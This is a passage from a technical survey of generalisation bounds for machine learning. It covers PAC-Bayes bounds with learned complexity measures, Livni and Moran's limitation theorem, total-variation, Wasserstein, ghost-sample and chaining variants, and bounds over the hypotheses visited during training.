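μ(h, S) = m · [ β · (training loss) + (1 − β) · (norm) ].

The norms are two distances from initialisation, the sum of squared weights, the path norm, and a quantity based on the product of the layers' norms. For comparison, Viallard and colleagues also replaced the norm with the difference between test loss and training loss, which would be unavailable in a real application because it requires the test set.

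When the complexity function was the actual gap, the test error fell quickly as β rose to 0.3, and the bound stayed close to the error. With the norms and a uniform prior, test errors and bounds improved only from about β = 0.7, and the distance between them grew. Learning the prior from half the data kept the bounds tight in that range. The sum of squared weights did badly at every β because SGLD failed to minimise the mixture.

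Viallard and colleagues take this as a sign that norms predict the gap poorly. The experiments by Jiang and colleagues support that view for some of the norms, but the scale of the norms is also a problem here. In a newly initialised network of this kind, the squared weights add up to about 32, while the loss cannot exceed 1. At β = 0.7, a change of 2.4 in that sum outweighs the whole range of the loss. A norm with values this large would give a poor bound even if it ranked all networks perfectly, whereas Kendall's τ does not depend on scale.

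### A network trained to predict the gap

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Complexity Measures*, proposed learning the complexity measure from data. Their neural network takes training examples, further inputs, and another model's predictions on both, and estimates that model's generalisation gap. They trained it on snapshots of many models whose gaps they had measured. On a simple sine-curve fitting task, its predictions explained 96% of the variance in the gap. Adding the predicted gap to the training loss as a penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR from 79.8% to 81.2%, while a model four times larger reached 80.5% without the penalty.

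Viallard and colleagues used a simpler predictor that takes a network's weights as input, because SGLD needs a gradient with respect to the weights. To get its training data, they trained more than a thousand networks on between 1% and 90% of the examples and used the rest to measure the generalisation gap after every epoch. The predictor f has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and divides the weights by their overall length before processing them.

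This third study uses only the uniform prior of Corollary 4. An ordinary SGD run first produces a network h_SGD, and SGLD then starts from h_SGD. There are two versions of μ:

- μ(h, S) = m · |f(h, S) − f(h_SGD, S)|, which favours networks whose predicted gap is like that of h_SGD;
- μ(h, S) = m · f(h, S), which favours networks with a small predicted gap.

Both versions of the learned predictor gave tight bounds, close to those from the actual gap. When a norm replaced f, every mean bound was 1, which is vacuous. In the first version, this happened because an untrained h′ has a very different norm from h_SGD. If the norms differ by 5, Corollary 4 guarantees only that a network with no training errors has an error of at most 99.3%. Viallard and colleagues call the result for the learned predictor an encouraging step towards tight bounds without data-trained priors. They also report that the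 predictor's performance changed drastically with the batch size, the learning rate and the data split used to train it.

However, a tight bound is little evidence that f predicts well. Since f estimates a number between 0 and 1, usually a small one, the difference between μ(h′, S) and μ(h, S) is almost automatically small compared with m. A predictor that returned 0.01 for every network would make this difference exactly zero and give the tightest bound.

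### Whether the theorem covers the tight values

Corollary 4's guarantee applies to a network drawn from the exact Gibbs distribution. If a sampler's distribution is within total variation distance t of the exact one, the probability of failure rises from δ to at most δ + t, so a small sampling error has little effect. For a network that comes straight from training, t is 1, so no guarantee remains.

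The bounds for the actual gap show this problem because Viallard and colleagues skipped SGLD there and evaluated h_SGD itself. They note that some of these bounds were below the test error, and explain that this is normal when h_SGD has a large gap, because the Gibbs distribution is then unlikely to produce it. Suppose that h_SGD has a gap of 0.02, an untrained h′ has none, and μ is m times the gap. With m = 60,000 examples, μ(h′, S) − μ(h_SGD, S) is −1,200, and adding the constant 13.6 still leaves a negative number. The binary kl is never negative, so the inequality is false for h_SGD.

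The same objection applies to the learned predictor, although those runs did include SGLD. At h_SGD, the first version of μ is already at its minimum of zero. Viallard and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold and restarted whenever an epoch failed to reduce the mean loss, and stopped if the rate reached 10⁻¹⁰. No epoch could reduce the loss below zero, so if they followed this rule as described, SGLD ended with h almost exactly at h_SGD. The low training error would then come from the SGD run, which the theorem does not cover, and the small complexity term from a μ that hardly distinguishes h from h′.

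What would an exact sample look like? Let G be the set of networks with at most 1% training error, and suppose that μ on G is nowhere more than Δ below its average under the prior. Jensen's inequality bounds the normalising constant Z from below, which gives

ρ_S(G) ≤ e^Δ · π(G).

For a typical h′ and an h in G where μ is lowest, Δ is also about the size of μ(h′, S) − μ(h, S), so a tight bound requires a small Δ. For example, to guarantee a true error of 2% for a network with 1% training error, μ(h′, S) − μ(h, S) can be at most about 174. An exact sample then has a fair chance of lying in G only if uniformly random weights reach 1% training error with a probability of about e^(−174), or 10^(−76). This would be the probability if each of the 7,790 weights could take any value in 98% of its range. Nobody has measured the actual probability, but such tolerance seems very unlikely for a network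 this small.

If random weights do this less often, an exact sample will usually be a network that has learned nothing, because neither version of μ contains the training error and an untrained network also has almost no generalisation gap. Its error would be around 90%, and Corollary 4 would correctly bound it by about 91%. This is the trade-off described earlier for a constant μ, and starting SGLD from a trained network hides it but does not remove it.

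In an extreme case, where f is constant and a larger network has memorised 60,000 random labels, the training error and the complexity difference are both zero. The formula then puts the true error below 0.03%, when it is really 90%. A good predictor would avoid this by assigning the memorising network a large gap. But the user would then be relying on the accuracy of f, which is better tested on new networks, as Lee and colleagues did, than through Corollary 4.

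The values with data-trained priors in the first two studies are more credible. There μ includes the training loss, usually with a large factor, so the Gibbs distribution can favour networks that fit the data. SGLD also has to find such networks, because it does not start from one. Still, both h and h′ are only approximate samples after ten epochs, and the distance t is unknown for both. An ordinary test set also needs no assumption about sampling, and it gave a tighter bound in the earlier example with split data.

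The bound by Lee and colleagues is better suited to a predictor applied to ordinary trained networks, because it does not require a Gibbs distribution. It is based on how often the gap exceeds the prediction by more than a chosen ε in n independent training runs, each on its own sample. In the slightly improved version by Viallard and colleagues, if this never happens in 1,000 runs, then with 95% confidence it happens in at most 4.3% of future runs. The true gaps in the 1,000 runs are unknown, but could be estimated on large held-out sets. Independence is harder to achieve, because training samples drawn from a single dataset such as MNIST overlap, and the theorem then no longer applies.

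## Changing the distance or the prior so that PAC-Bayes covers infinite classes

Drawing hypotheses at random keeps the KL divergence finite under a continuous prior, but it does not always give a useful bound. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) presents a very easy learning problem for which no KL-based bound gives a distribution-free guarantee. Three known ways to avoid this limitation are to use a different distance between distributions, a prior that may depend on more of the data, or a chain of increasingly fine approximations to the learned hypothesis.

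### A class that no fixed prior can cover

Livni and Moran's problem uses threshold rules on the natural numbers, which label a number −1 up to the threshold and +1 above it. This class has VC dimension 1. If some threshold labels all the data correctly, any learner that outputs a threshold consistent with its sample needs fewer than 50 examples to reach an error below 1/4 with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

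**Theorem.** Take any sample size m, any algorithm that turns a sample S into a posterior ρ_S, and any number N, however large. Then there is a distribution D, with some threshold that makes no errors on it, such that for every prior π, with probability at least 1/16 over S,

KL(ρ_S‖π) > N, or the average true risk under ρ_S is above 1/4.

The prior may even depend on D. According to the NeurIPS (2020) meta-review, some referees objected that there are tighter PAC-Bayes bounds than the one in the paper. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's bound can fail too. Their reply seems right, because an arbitrarily large KL divergence makes any bound that increases with it useless.

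D may depend on the algorithm, and no single distribution is hard for all algorithms. If we know how the inputs are distributed, we can place 20 thresholds so that about 5% of the inputs fall between each neighbouring pair, take a uniform prior over the 20, and output the one with the fewest training errors. The KL divergence is then ln 20 ≈ 3.0. But this learner works only for the distribution it was designed for.

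To see why the divergence grows, suppose the inputs are uniform over the integers from 1 to n, the true threshold is in the middle, and the learner outputs the largest training input labelled −1. This output is one of the roughly n/m integers just below the middle. A prior fixed before the sample has to spread its probability over those integers, so the KL divergence is usually about ln(n/m), which grows without bound as n increases.

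A learner can soften this by spreading its posterior over several thresholds. Livni and Moran give the example of a posterior over the thresholds at all m training inputs, which gives more probability to thresholds with fewer training errors. As we move from left to right, the probability of predicting +1 rises from 0 to 1 in m jumps, so at least one jump is 1/m or more. That jump occurs at a training input, and if we move the input within the gap between its neighbours, the jump moves with it. We can therefore still locate the input from the posterior, and the posterior's KL divergence from any prior is typically of order (ln n)/m² or more, up to smaller factors.

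For an arbitrary learner, the proof uses Ramsey theory, the part of combinatorics that finds regular patterns inside large structures. Every learner has some subset of the numbers on which its prediction at a point depends almost entirely on the labels and on how many training inputs lie below the point. The proof takes D to be uniform over this subset and puts the true threshold in the middle. Noga Alon and colleagues had used a similar argument against differentially private learners. They needed only one bad sample, whereas Livni and Moran had to show that the divergence is large on many samples.

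The regular subset may be a tiny part of the whole. Its guaranteed size depends on the logarithm of n taken m times, so the theorem implies only that the sample size needed for a useful KL-based bound grows at least like log* n. Here log* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm to bring n down to 1, which is 5 for n = 2^65536.

On a real computer, the obstacle hardly matters for thresholds. With 64-bit numbers there are at most 2^64 thresholds, and a uniform prior gives each a KL divergence of 44. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the term added to the training error is 0.049, slightly less than the VC bound's 0.057. The theorem still shows that PAC-Bayes with the KL divergence and a fixed prior cannot replace VC theory in explaining why such classes are learnable.

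### Total variation in place of the KL divergence

Amit and colleagues replace the KL divergence between posterior and prior with the total variation distance, which is at most 1 even when the KL divergence is infinite. For example, a posterior that samples from a continuous prior with probability 0.99 and returns one fixed weight vector with probability 0.01 has infinite KL divergence from the prior, but a total variation distance of only 0.01.

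The derivation has the same outline as the KL version. It needs a two-sided uniform-convergence bound u that holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

1. If a function takes values between 0 and M, its average under ρ exceeds its average under π by at most M·T. This replaces the Donsker–Varadhan inequality.
2. Apply this to f(h) = 2(m − 1)·gap(h)². Its largest value is 2(m − 1) times the largest squared gap in the class, which is at most u² with probability at least 1 − δ/2.
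3. For a fixed h, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the mean of exp(f(h)) over samples is at most m. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the average of f under the prior is then at most ln(2m/δ).
4. Add the two limits and divide by 2(m − 1). The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior ρ satisfies

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R_S] + √( u²T + ln(2m/δ) / (2(m − 1)) ).

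If we set negative gaps to zero before squaring, a one-sided bound u is enough, so Nagarajan and Kolter's objection to two-sided uniform convergence does not apply to the method itself.

There is also a more direct argument, which Amit and colleagues do not use. The two distributions share all but a fraction T of their probability, and on the remaining part the average gaps differ by at most 2u. The prior's own average gap obeys Hoeffding's inequality, since the prior is fixed. So the gap of the posterior is at most √(ln(2/δ)/2m) + 2uT. These are the two results for u = 0.2, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05:

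| T | Bound of Amit and colleagues | Direct argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.414 |
| 0.25 | 0.103 | 0.114 |
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.014 |

In both columns, the value moves gradually from the guarantee for a distribution fixed in advance towards a uniform guarantee. This is a real interpolation, unlike the weighted average of two known bounds that we could put into μ. Amit and colleagues point out that their bound covers one-dimensional linear classifiers, where the KL version fails, but it does so only because it uses the VC bound for that class as u.

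### Whether the new bound always improves on the old one

The new bound can be slightly worse than the original uniform-convergence (UC) bound. At T = 1 the result is 0.202 instead of 0.2, and u must hold with failure probability δ/2 instead of δ. For a single learned threshold on the real line, with m = 10,000, the VC bound alone gives 0.057 and the new bound gives 0.064. If u is already below 0.025, the new bound is worse at every T. Amit and colleagues' claim in their introduction that the bound "only improves over the original UC bound" is therefore not quite true, but their later statement that it is "at worst, roughly the same" is accurate.

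A more serious problem is that T is usually close to 1. If a posterior puts all its probability on hypotheses with total prior probability p, then T is at least 1 − p. For a single hypothesis under a continuous prior, T is exactly 1. In the class of 2²⁰ hypotheses, a posterior spread over 142,000 of them has a KL divergence of 2 but a T of 0.86. In this example, the union bound gives u = 0.030, the total variation bound gives 0.038, and the KL bounds give values between 0.016 and 0.042, depending on their form.

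Because losses lie between 0 and 1, the posterior's average training error can be at most T below the prior's. If untrained networks misclassify 90% of MNIST digits and the learned posterior misclassifies 1%, then T is at least 0.89. The factor √T is then at least 0.94, so the bound is at most 6% below u.

The method gains nothing when u is vacuous. If u is 1, T must be below 0.0094 to add only 0.1 to the training error, and the posterior's training error is then at most 0.0094 lower than the prior's. In general the added term is at least √T, which is never smaller than T, so the bound on the true risk cannot fall below the prior's average training error. The method therefore helps only if u is informative and most hypotheses under the prior are already good, as they might be with a prior learned from separate data.

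### Distance between hypotheses

Total variation T ignores how similar two hypotheses are. If π and ρ each put all their probability on one weight vector, T is as large when the two vectors differ by 0.01 as when they are far apart. The Wasserstein distance W accounts for similarity by measuring the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn π into ρ. In this example, W is the distance between the two vectors.

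If a function of the weights changes by at most K per unit of distance, its averages under ρ and π differ by at most K·W. Applying this to the squared gap, Amit and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R_S] + √( K·W + ln(2m/δ) / (2(m − 1)) ),

provided that the squared gap has this smoothness with probability at least 1 − δ/2. K must shrink like 1/m for the bound to shrink at the usual rate.

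The smoothness assumption is strong. The slope of the squared gap is at most twice the gap times the slope of the gap, which is the difference between the average gradient of the loss on new data and on the sample. We can therefore take K = 2·u·u′, where u and u′ bound the gap and the difference in gradients, respectively, for all hypotheses at once. This replaces one uniform-convergence assumption with two. The smoothness assumption also excludes the 0–1 loss for classifiers with continuous weights, because that loss is discontinuous in the weights. Amit and colleagues leave open whether high-probability bounds with such distances are possible without assuming uniform convergence.

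They work out the linear regression case. Inputs have length at most r, the weight vector h has length at most 1/r, labels lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is a quarter of the squared error. In d dimensions, u is of order √(d/m) and u′ of order r√(d/m), so the added term is of order √(r·W·d/m). Since r·W cannot exceed 2, this order is never worse than the uniform bound's. With the paper's constants, however, the Wasserstein bound can be nearly three times as large.

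In their simulation, d is 10 and both distributions are Gaussians, with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight for the posterior. These are the resulting bounds on the loss, averaged over ten runs:

| Standard deviation of prior | m | Uniform | Wasserstein | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.62 | 2.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 3.32 | 1.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 6.62 | 0.76 | 1.58 |
| 0.0001 | 400 | 3.32 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

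The test loss is 0.021 throughout. The Wasserstein bound is always well below the uniform one, and it beats the KL bound when the prior is much narrower than the posterior. When exact weight vectors replace both Gaussians, the KL bound does not exist, but Amit and colleagues report that the Wasserstein bound still improves considerably on the uniform one.

But the simulated task leaves almost nothing to learn. The linear signal never exceeds 0.01, while the label noise ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. A predictor that always outputs 0 has an expected loss of about 0.0208, the same as the learned predictor, and is exactly at the centre of the prior. The posterior therefore hardly has to move, which is the most favourable case for any bound that grows with distance from the prior. The experiment confirms the formulas but gives no evidence that the bound stays small when learning requires a real change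 in the weights.

Other researchers treat the choice of distance more generally. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) obtains Wasserstein, total variation, KL and χ² bounds as special cases of one framework. In the same year, Viallard, Maxime Haddouche, Umut Şimşekli and Benjamin Guedj derived bounds by interpolating between divergences in *Tighter generalisation bounds via interpolation*.

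### A prior that depends on a ghost sample

The second way around Livni and Moran's theorem keeps the KL divergence but relaxes the rule that the prior must not depend on the sample. As in the proof of the VC bound, the argument introduces a ghost sample of m further examples and pairs each training example with a ghost example. The prior may depend on all 2m examples, but not on which member of each pair is the training example. Unlike a prior learned from half of the data, such a prior depends on every training example. Jean-Yves Audibert and Olivier Catoni used priors of this kind in the early 2000s. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, connected them to information-theoretic bounds and proved faster rates for them.

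The usual proof still works with one change. Let a fair coin decide which member of each pair is the training example. Once we hold the pairs fixed, the prior is fixed too, and only the coin tosses are random. For a fixed h, the ghost risk minus the empirical risk is an average of m differences in loss, each between −1 and 1 and with a random sign. The mean of exp(λ · this average) over the tosses is at most exp(λ²/(2m)), which takes the place of Hoeffding's lemma. Averaging over the ghost sample at the end turns the ghost risk into the true risk. With probability at least 1 − δ over S, every posterior ρ satisfies

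E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R_S] + ( K̄ + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λ/(2m),

where K̄ is the average of KL(ρ‖π) over ghost samples. At the best λ, the added terms come to √( 2(K̄ + ln(1/δ)) / m ), twice as much as with an ordinary prior and the same divergence.

Suppose a learner always outputs a threshold at one of its training inputs, and let the prior be uniform over the thresholds at all 2m inputs. For m = 10,000, the KL divergence is ln 20,000 ≈ 9.9, regardless of the domain's size. The added terms are 0.051 at δ = 0.05, close to the 0.057 from the VC bound. If the posterior is instead spread evenly over the thresholds at 500 training inputs, the KL divergence is 3.7 and the added terms fall to 0.037. Livni and Moran's theorem does not apply here, because it covers priors that may depend on D but not on the sample.

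Grünwald and colleagues extend the argument to every class of finite VC dimension d by constructing a version of empirical risk minimisation for which the KL divergence is at most d ln(2m). The learner must break ties consistently, meaning that if it outputs h on a sample, it must still output h after we relabel that sample with h's predictions and add any examples that h labels correctly. A fixed order of preference among the hypotheses, such as always choosing the smallest of the best thresholds, guarantees this.

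The consistency rule limits the number of possible outputs. With the 2m examples fixed, the training set can be any choice of one example from each pair. If the learner outputs h for one choice, it would also output h when trained on all 2m examples with the labels that h gives them. Each possible output therefore corresponds to a different labelling of the 2m inputs. By Sauer's lemma there are at most about (2m)^d such labellings, and a uniform prior over the possible outputs gives the result.

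For d = 10 and m = 10,000, the added terms are 0.143, compared with 0.138 for the VC bound. Without a rule for ties, a deterministic learner could have a different output for each of the 2^m choices. The KL divergence could then reach m ln 2, which makes the PAC-Bayes bound vacuous. The VC bound holds however the learner breaks ties.

This derivation uses the PAC-Bayes argument to prove a VC-type bound without assuming one, though it takes the ghost sample and the counting of labellings from Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A similar count works for learners whose output we can rebuild from k of the training examples, such as a classifier that depends only on a few points near its boundary. For these learners, the KL divergence is at most k ln(2m), even if the class has infinite VC dimension.

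A drawback is that K̄ is an average over unobserved data. The bounds d ln(2m) and k ln(2m) avoid this problem because they hold for every ghost sample, but for other learners K̄ may be impossible to compute.

For a given learner, the prior with the smallest average K̄ is the average of the learner's outputs over all the coin tosses, with the pairs held fixed. With this prior, the KL divergence averaged over all the randomness equals the conditional mutual information introduced by Steinke and Zakynthinou, so their bounds are ghost-sample PAC-Bayes bounds with the best prior, averaged over samples. Raef Bassily and colleagues proved in 2018 that the ordinary mutual information can be arbitrarily large for learners of a class with finite VC dimension, a weakness it shares with the KL divergence under a fixed prior. *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (2024) generalises the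 conditional version to other divergences.

### When the complexity term shrinks faster

With noisy labels, the training error does not go to zero and standard PAC-Bayes bounds shrink like √(KL/m). Grünwald and colleagues improve on this when hypotheses that are nearly as good as the best one, h*, also have nearly the same losses. Their assumption, called a Bernstein condition, is that for some β between 0 and 1 and some constant B every h in the class satisfies

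the mean of ( ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h*, z) )² ≤ B · ( R(h) − R(h*) )^β.

The condition always holds with β = 0. Under the condition, the complexity term is of order (K̄/m)^(1/(2−β)), which is the usual √(K̄/m) for β = 0 and K̄/m for β = 1.

Random label noise gives β = 1. Suppose h* predicts the correct labels, and noise flips each label with probability p below 1/2. If h differs from h* on a fraction q of inputs, the mean squared difference in their losses is q, and the true risk of h is higher by (1 − 2p)q, so the condition holds with B = 1/(1 − 2p). On a sample, h can have lower empirical risk than h* only if noise flips more than half the labels where the two disagree, and a nearly optimal hypothesis disagrees with h* on few inputs.

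For thresholds with p = 0.1, and a learner that picks the smallest of the best thresholds, the constants in the paper give these limits on the expected gap:

| m | Square-root form | Faster form |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

These guarantees hold on average over samples. The high-probability version has a further term of order ln(1/δ)/√m. Some term of order 1/√m is unavoidable, because even the training error of a hypothesis fixed in advance fluctuates by that much. The improvement is that K̄ no longer multiplies this term. But its constant is so large that, for p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the term alone exceeds 1 until m reaches about 420,000.

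The user also has to know β. If β is unknown, or the learner does not minimise the training error, the bound depends on the unknown h*, so it cannot be computed from the data. Grünwald and colleagues expect that this limitation can be removed but leave it for future work.

### Approximating a hypothesis in stages

Ghost-sample priors make the KL divergence finite by reducing the class to finitely many candidates. Chaining, a standard technique for bounding the largest gap in a class, instead approximates a hypothesis with increasing precision and adds a separate term to the bound for each refinement. Audibert and Bousquet (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Generic Chaining*, observed that the weights used in chaining can serve as priors. Audibert and Bousquet (2007), in *Combining PAC-Bayesian and Generic Chaining Bounds*, developed this into a general theorem, which they describe as the first PAC-Bayes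 bound to stay finite when the posterior is a single hypothesis.

Divide the class into cells, divide those into smaller cells, and so on, and choose one representative hypothesis in each cell. Let h_j be the representative of the cell that contains h at level j, with a single h₀ for the whole class at level 0. If the approximations converge to h, its gap is a sum:

gap(h) = gap(h₀) + [gap(h₁) − gap(h₀)] + [gap(h₂) − gap(h₁)] + …

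A PAC-Bayes argument bounds each bracket, with a separate prior over the representatives at each level. The main part of the resulting bound is

(3.7/√m) · [ √(K₁D₁) + √(K₂D₂) + … ].

K_j is the KL divergence between posterior and prior at level j, plus ln(j(j + 1)/δ). D_j is the mean squared difference in loss between h_j and the previous approximation. For classifiers, D_j is the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree. Finer levels have a larger K_j but a smaller D_j, so the sum can be finite even when the KL divergence of the exact hypothesis is infinite.

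As an example, suppose thresholds lie between 0 and 1 and inputs are uniform on that interval. Level j divides the interval into 2^j equal parts, with the midpoints as representatives and a uniform prior over them. For a single threshold and δ = 0.05, K₁ is 4.4 and D₁ is 1/4, while K₁₀ is 14.6 and D₁₀ is about 0.0005. The whole sum is 4.6. With m = 10,000, the main part of the chaining bound is about 0.17, more than three times the 0.051 from a ghost-sample prior. The chaining bound has no ln m factor, but its constants are larger, so in this example it would be the smaller of the two only for sample sizes above 10⁶⁰.

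If the posterior is a single hypothesis, the theorem gives a chaining bound for the whole class and essentially the VC bound. If there is only one level, containing the entire class, it gives McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound, without the ln m term but with a larger constant. Audibert and Bousquet assume neither result, so both kinds of bound follow from one argument, and the levels in between combine them.

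The bound is hard to use on data. It contains averages over a ghost sample, and Audibert and Bousquet leave open how to remove these averages and how to construct the successive approximations in practice. They also could not derive Rademacher bounds from this bound, because their argument treats the training sample and the ghost sample differently.

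## Bounds over the hypotheses that training visits

Chaining works with cells that we fix before seeing the data. Another way to cover more than one hypothesis and less than the whole class is to let the sample choose a set and take the largest gap within it. Training a network suggests a natural set, namely all the weight vectors that the optimiser passes through. Write H_S for a set of hypotheses that depends on the sample S, and let

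maxgap(H_S) = sup over h in H_S of R(h) − R_S(h).

A bound on maxgap(H_S) is an algorithm-dependent bound if H_S contains only the learner's output, and a one-sided uniform-convergence bound if H_S is the whole class for every sample. The set of hypotheses visited over the 5,000 training steps lies between these two cases.

Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, point out that the usual bounds for the last step of training do not hold if someone looks at the data to decide when to stop. A bound for the whole training path holds for any stopping rule. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, give other cases where a bound over a set of hypotheses is useful, such as learning a data representation from the training sample and then choosing a predictor on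 top of it.

Nagarajan and Kolter's restricted class also left out hypotheses that the learner is unlikely to output. But the class was the same for every sample, so their bound evaluated each hypothesis on samples it had not been trained on. maxgap(H_S) evaluates the hypotheses in H_S only on the sample S.

### Why the Rademacher bound fails for a set chosen with the data

For a fixed set F, the expected largest gap is at most twice the average over samples of Rad_S(F), the empirical Rademacher complexity with losses in place of predictions. (With the 0–1 loss, Rad_S(F) is half the value computed from predictions of ±1, hence the factor of two.)

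Replacing F with H_S can make the bound false, even when H_S contains only one hypothesis. The Rademacher complexity of a single hypothesis is zero, however the learner chose it. For the best of the 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers, the bound would therefore give an expected gap of zero on 100 points, but the actual expected gap is 0.16. The proof fails at the step that swaps a training example with its ghost counterpart. The swap is valid for a fixed set, but here it changes S and therefore H_S, because the learner fitted H_S to the training example without seeing the ghost example.

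The simplest repair replaces H_S with its union over all possible samples, which is a fixed set. Foster and colleagues object that this union can be very rich. For a network that can fit any labels, the union includes the networks that memorised random labels. The other repairs keep H_S and add a term to the bound for how strongly H_S depends on the sample.

Foster and colleagues use stability for this. They call a family of sets β-stable if, whenever two samples differ in one example, every h in the first set has a counterpart in the second whose loss differs by at most β at every point. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H_S then satisfies

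R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + min(2·Rad*, χ) + (1 + 2βm) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

To define χ, we replace a training example, take the largest increase in loss on the original example from any hypothesis in the old set to any in the new one, and average these increases. Rad* is a Rademacher complexity in which the random signs also determine the training set. Given two samples, S and T, and a random sign σᵢ for each position i, the i-th training example comes from S if σᵢ is +1 and from T if σᵢ is −1. The supremum is over the hypotheses in the set that the learner would produce from this mixture, evaluated on T.

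The theorem recovers both kinds of bound exactly as special cases. If the hypothesis set is fixed, β is 0 and Rad* is the ordinary Rademacher complexity, which gives the earlier Rademacher bound. If the set contains only the algorithm's output, χ is at most β, which gives Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound (β is defined here by replacing an example, so it is twice their parameter, which is defined by removing one). The theorem assumes neither bound, so it is a common source for both.

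However, Rad* is hard to use between the two ends. Tuci and colleagues point out that evaluating it for sets of more than one output would mean training on a number of mixtures exponential in m. At the single-output end, an example of T is in the training set half of the time, with sign −1, and outside it the other half, with sign +1. Averaging the signed losses shows that 2·Rad* is exactly the learner's expected gap. Rad* then only restates the quantity to be bounded, so the bound has to come from the stability term χ.

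### PAC-Bayes with distributions over sets

Dupuis and colleagues measure the dependence on the sample by information instead. In their theory the prior π and the posterior ρ_S are distributions over sets of hypotheses. For SGD, ρ_S is the distribution of the path given the sample, with the randomness coming from the choice of batches. The disintegrated PAC-Bayes bound never uses the fact that h is a single hypothesis, so it holds for sets too. For any function Φ of a set and a sample, with probability at least 1 − δ over S and a set H_S drawn from ρ_S,

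Φ(H_S, S) ≤ ln( ρ_S(H_S)/π(H_S) ) + ln(1/δ) + ln E_S E_π[exp(Φ)].

The choice of Φ matters. Dupuis and colleagues take λ·[maxgap(F) − 2·Rad_S(F)]. In the last term the set F comes from the prior and does not depend on S, so the ghost-sample argument works again and the mean of Φ over samples is at most zero. Changing one example moves maxgap by at most 1/m and 2·Rad_S by at most 2/m. The argument behind McDiarmid's inequality then limits the last term to 9λ²/(8m), and dividing by λ gives the main inequality:

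maxgap(H_S) ≤ 2·Rad_S(H_S) + [ ln( ρ_S(H_S)/π(H_S) ) + ln(1/δ) ] / λ + 9λ/(8m).

This bound uses the Rademacher complexity of the set that training produced, computed on the same sample that produced it. Because the set depends on the sample, the bound also includes the logarithm of ρ_S/π. A second version bounds the average of maxgap over the posterior, with KL(ρ_S‖π) replacing the logarithm.

If the prior and the posterior both put all their probability on the whole class, the logarithm is zero. At the best λ, the bound is 2·Rad_S(H) + 3√(ln(1/δ)/2m), a standard uniform-convergence bound. If every set has one member, the Rademacher term is zero, which leaves the disintegrated PAC-Bayes bound with 9λ/(8m) in place of λ/(8m). Taking Φ = λ·maxgap restores λ/(8m), because Hoeffding's lemma applies directly to single hypotheses.

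In an intermediate case, a class of 2²⁰ hypotheses is divided in advance into groups of K, and the learner chooses a group after seeing 10,000 examples. With a uniform prior over the groups, the information term is ln(2²⁰/K). At δ = 0.05 and the best λ, Massart's lemma and the main inequality give bounds of 0.087 for K = 1, 0.104 for K = 1,024 and 0.089 for the whole class. The union bound gives 0.029 for the whole class. Taking Φ = λ·maxgap recovers this value, because covering a group contributes ln K and choosing it contributes ln(2²⁰/K), which sum to ln 2²⁰ for every K. The bound can be smaller only if the hypotheses within a group behave alike, as those from neighbouring training steps may, or if the posterior spreads over many groups.

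As in ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds, the information term is infinite if the prior is continuous and the path is a deterministic function of the sample. Dupuis and colleagues can calculate it for Langevin dynamics, the continuous-time version of SGLD, which follows the gradient of the training loss with Gaussian noise of variance σ² per unit of time. With pure noise as the prior,

KL(ρ_S‖π) = (1/(2σ²)) · (the integral over training time of the mean squared length of the gradient).

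Suppose σ² is 0.0002, the mean squared gradient is 0.01 and training lasts 10 units of time. The KL divergence is then 250, which adds about 0.34 to the bound with 10,000 examples. The divergence keeps growing as long as training continues. A prior that follows the gradient of the true risk does better, because the divergence then depends only on the difference between the gradients of the empirical and true risks, which shrinks as the number of examples m grows. Nobody can run such a prior, but the difference can be bounded if the loss changes at a limited rate.

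### Random-set stability and the integer J

*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci and colleagues, July 2025) replaces the information term with a stability assumption. It adapts Foster and colleagues' definition of stability to algorithms that make random choices U, such as the order of the batches. The definition compares the sets of hypotheses that training visits on two samples that differ in J examples, with the same U for both. A hypothesis is picked from the first set by any rule that uses the set and its sample. The algorithm is random-set stable with parameter β if the second set always contains a counterpart whose loss at any given example differs by at most Jβ, on average over U.

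If J divides m, the expected largest gap then satisfies

E[ maxgap(H_S) ] ≤ 2 · E[ Rad_J(H_S) ] + 2Jβ,

where Rad_J is the Rademacher complexity of the trained set on J fresh examples. The proof goes as follows.

1. Split the training sample into m/J blocks of J examples. The largest gap belongs to some hypothesis h in H_S, and it is the average over blocks of R(h) minus the mean loss of h on the block.
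2. For one block, swap its J examples for fresh ones and train again with the same U. The new set contains a counterpart of h. Using its losses in place of those of h costs at most Jβ for the true risk and Jβ for the block, which makes 2Jβ.
3. The new set has never seen the original block, so the block is a fresh sample for it. The ghost-sample argument now works and gives 2·Rad_J.

A larger J leaves more fresh examples for measuring the set, but the set must then remain stable under a bigger change in the training data.

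For a single output, the Rademacher term is zero and the best choice is J = 1, which bounds the expected gap by 2β. The direct stability argument gives β because it compares losses only once, so the theorem recovers the stability bound up to a factor of two. For a fixed set, β is zero and J = m gives exactly the usual bound on the expected largest gap, 2·Rad_m(H).

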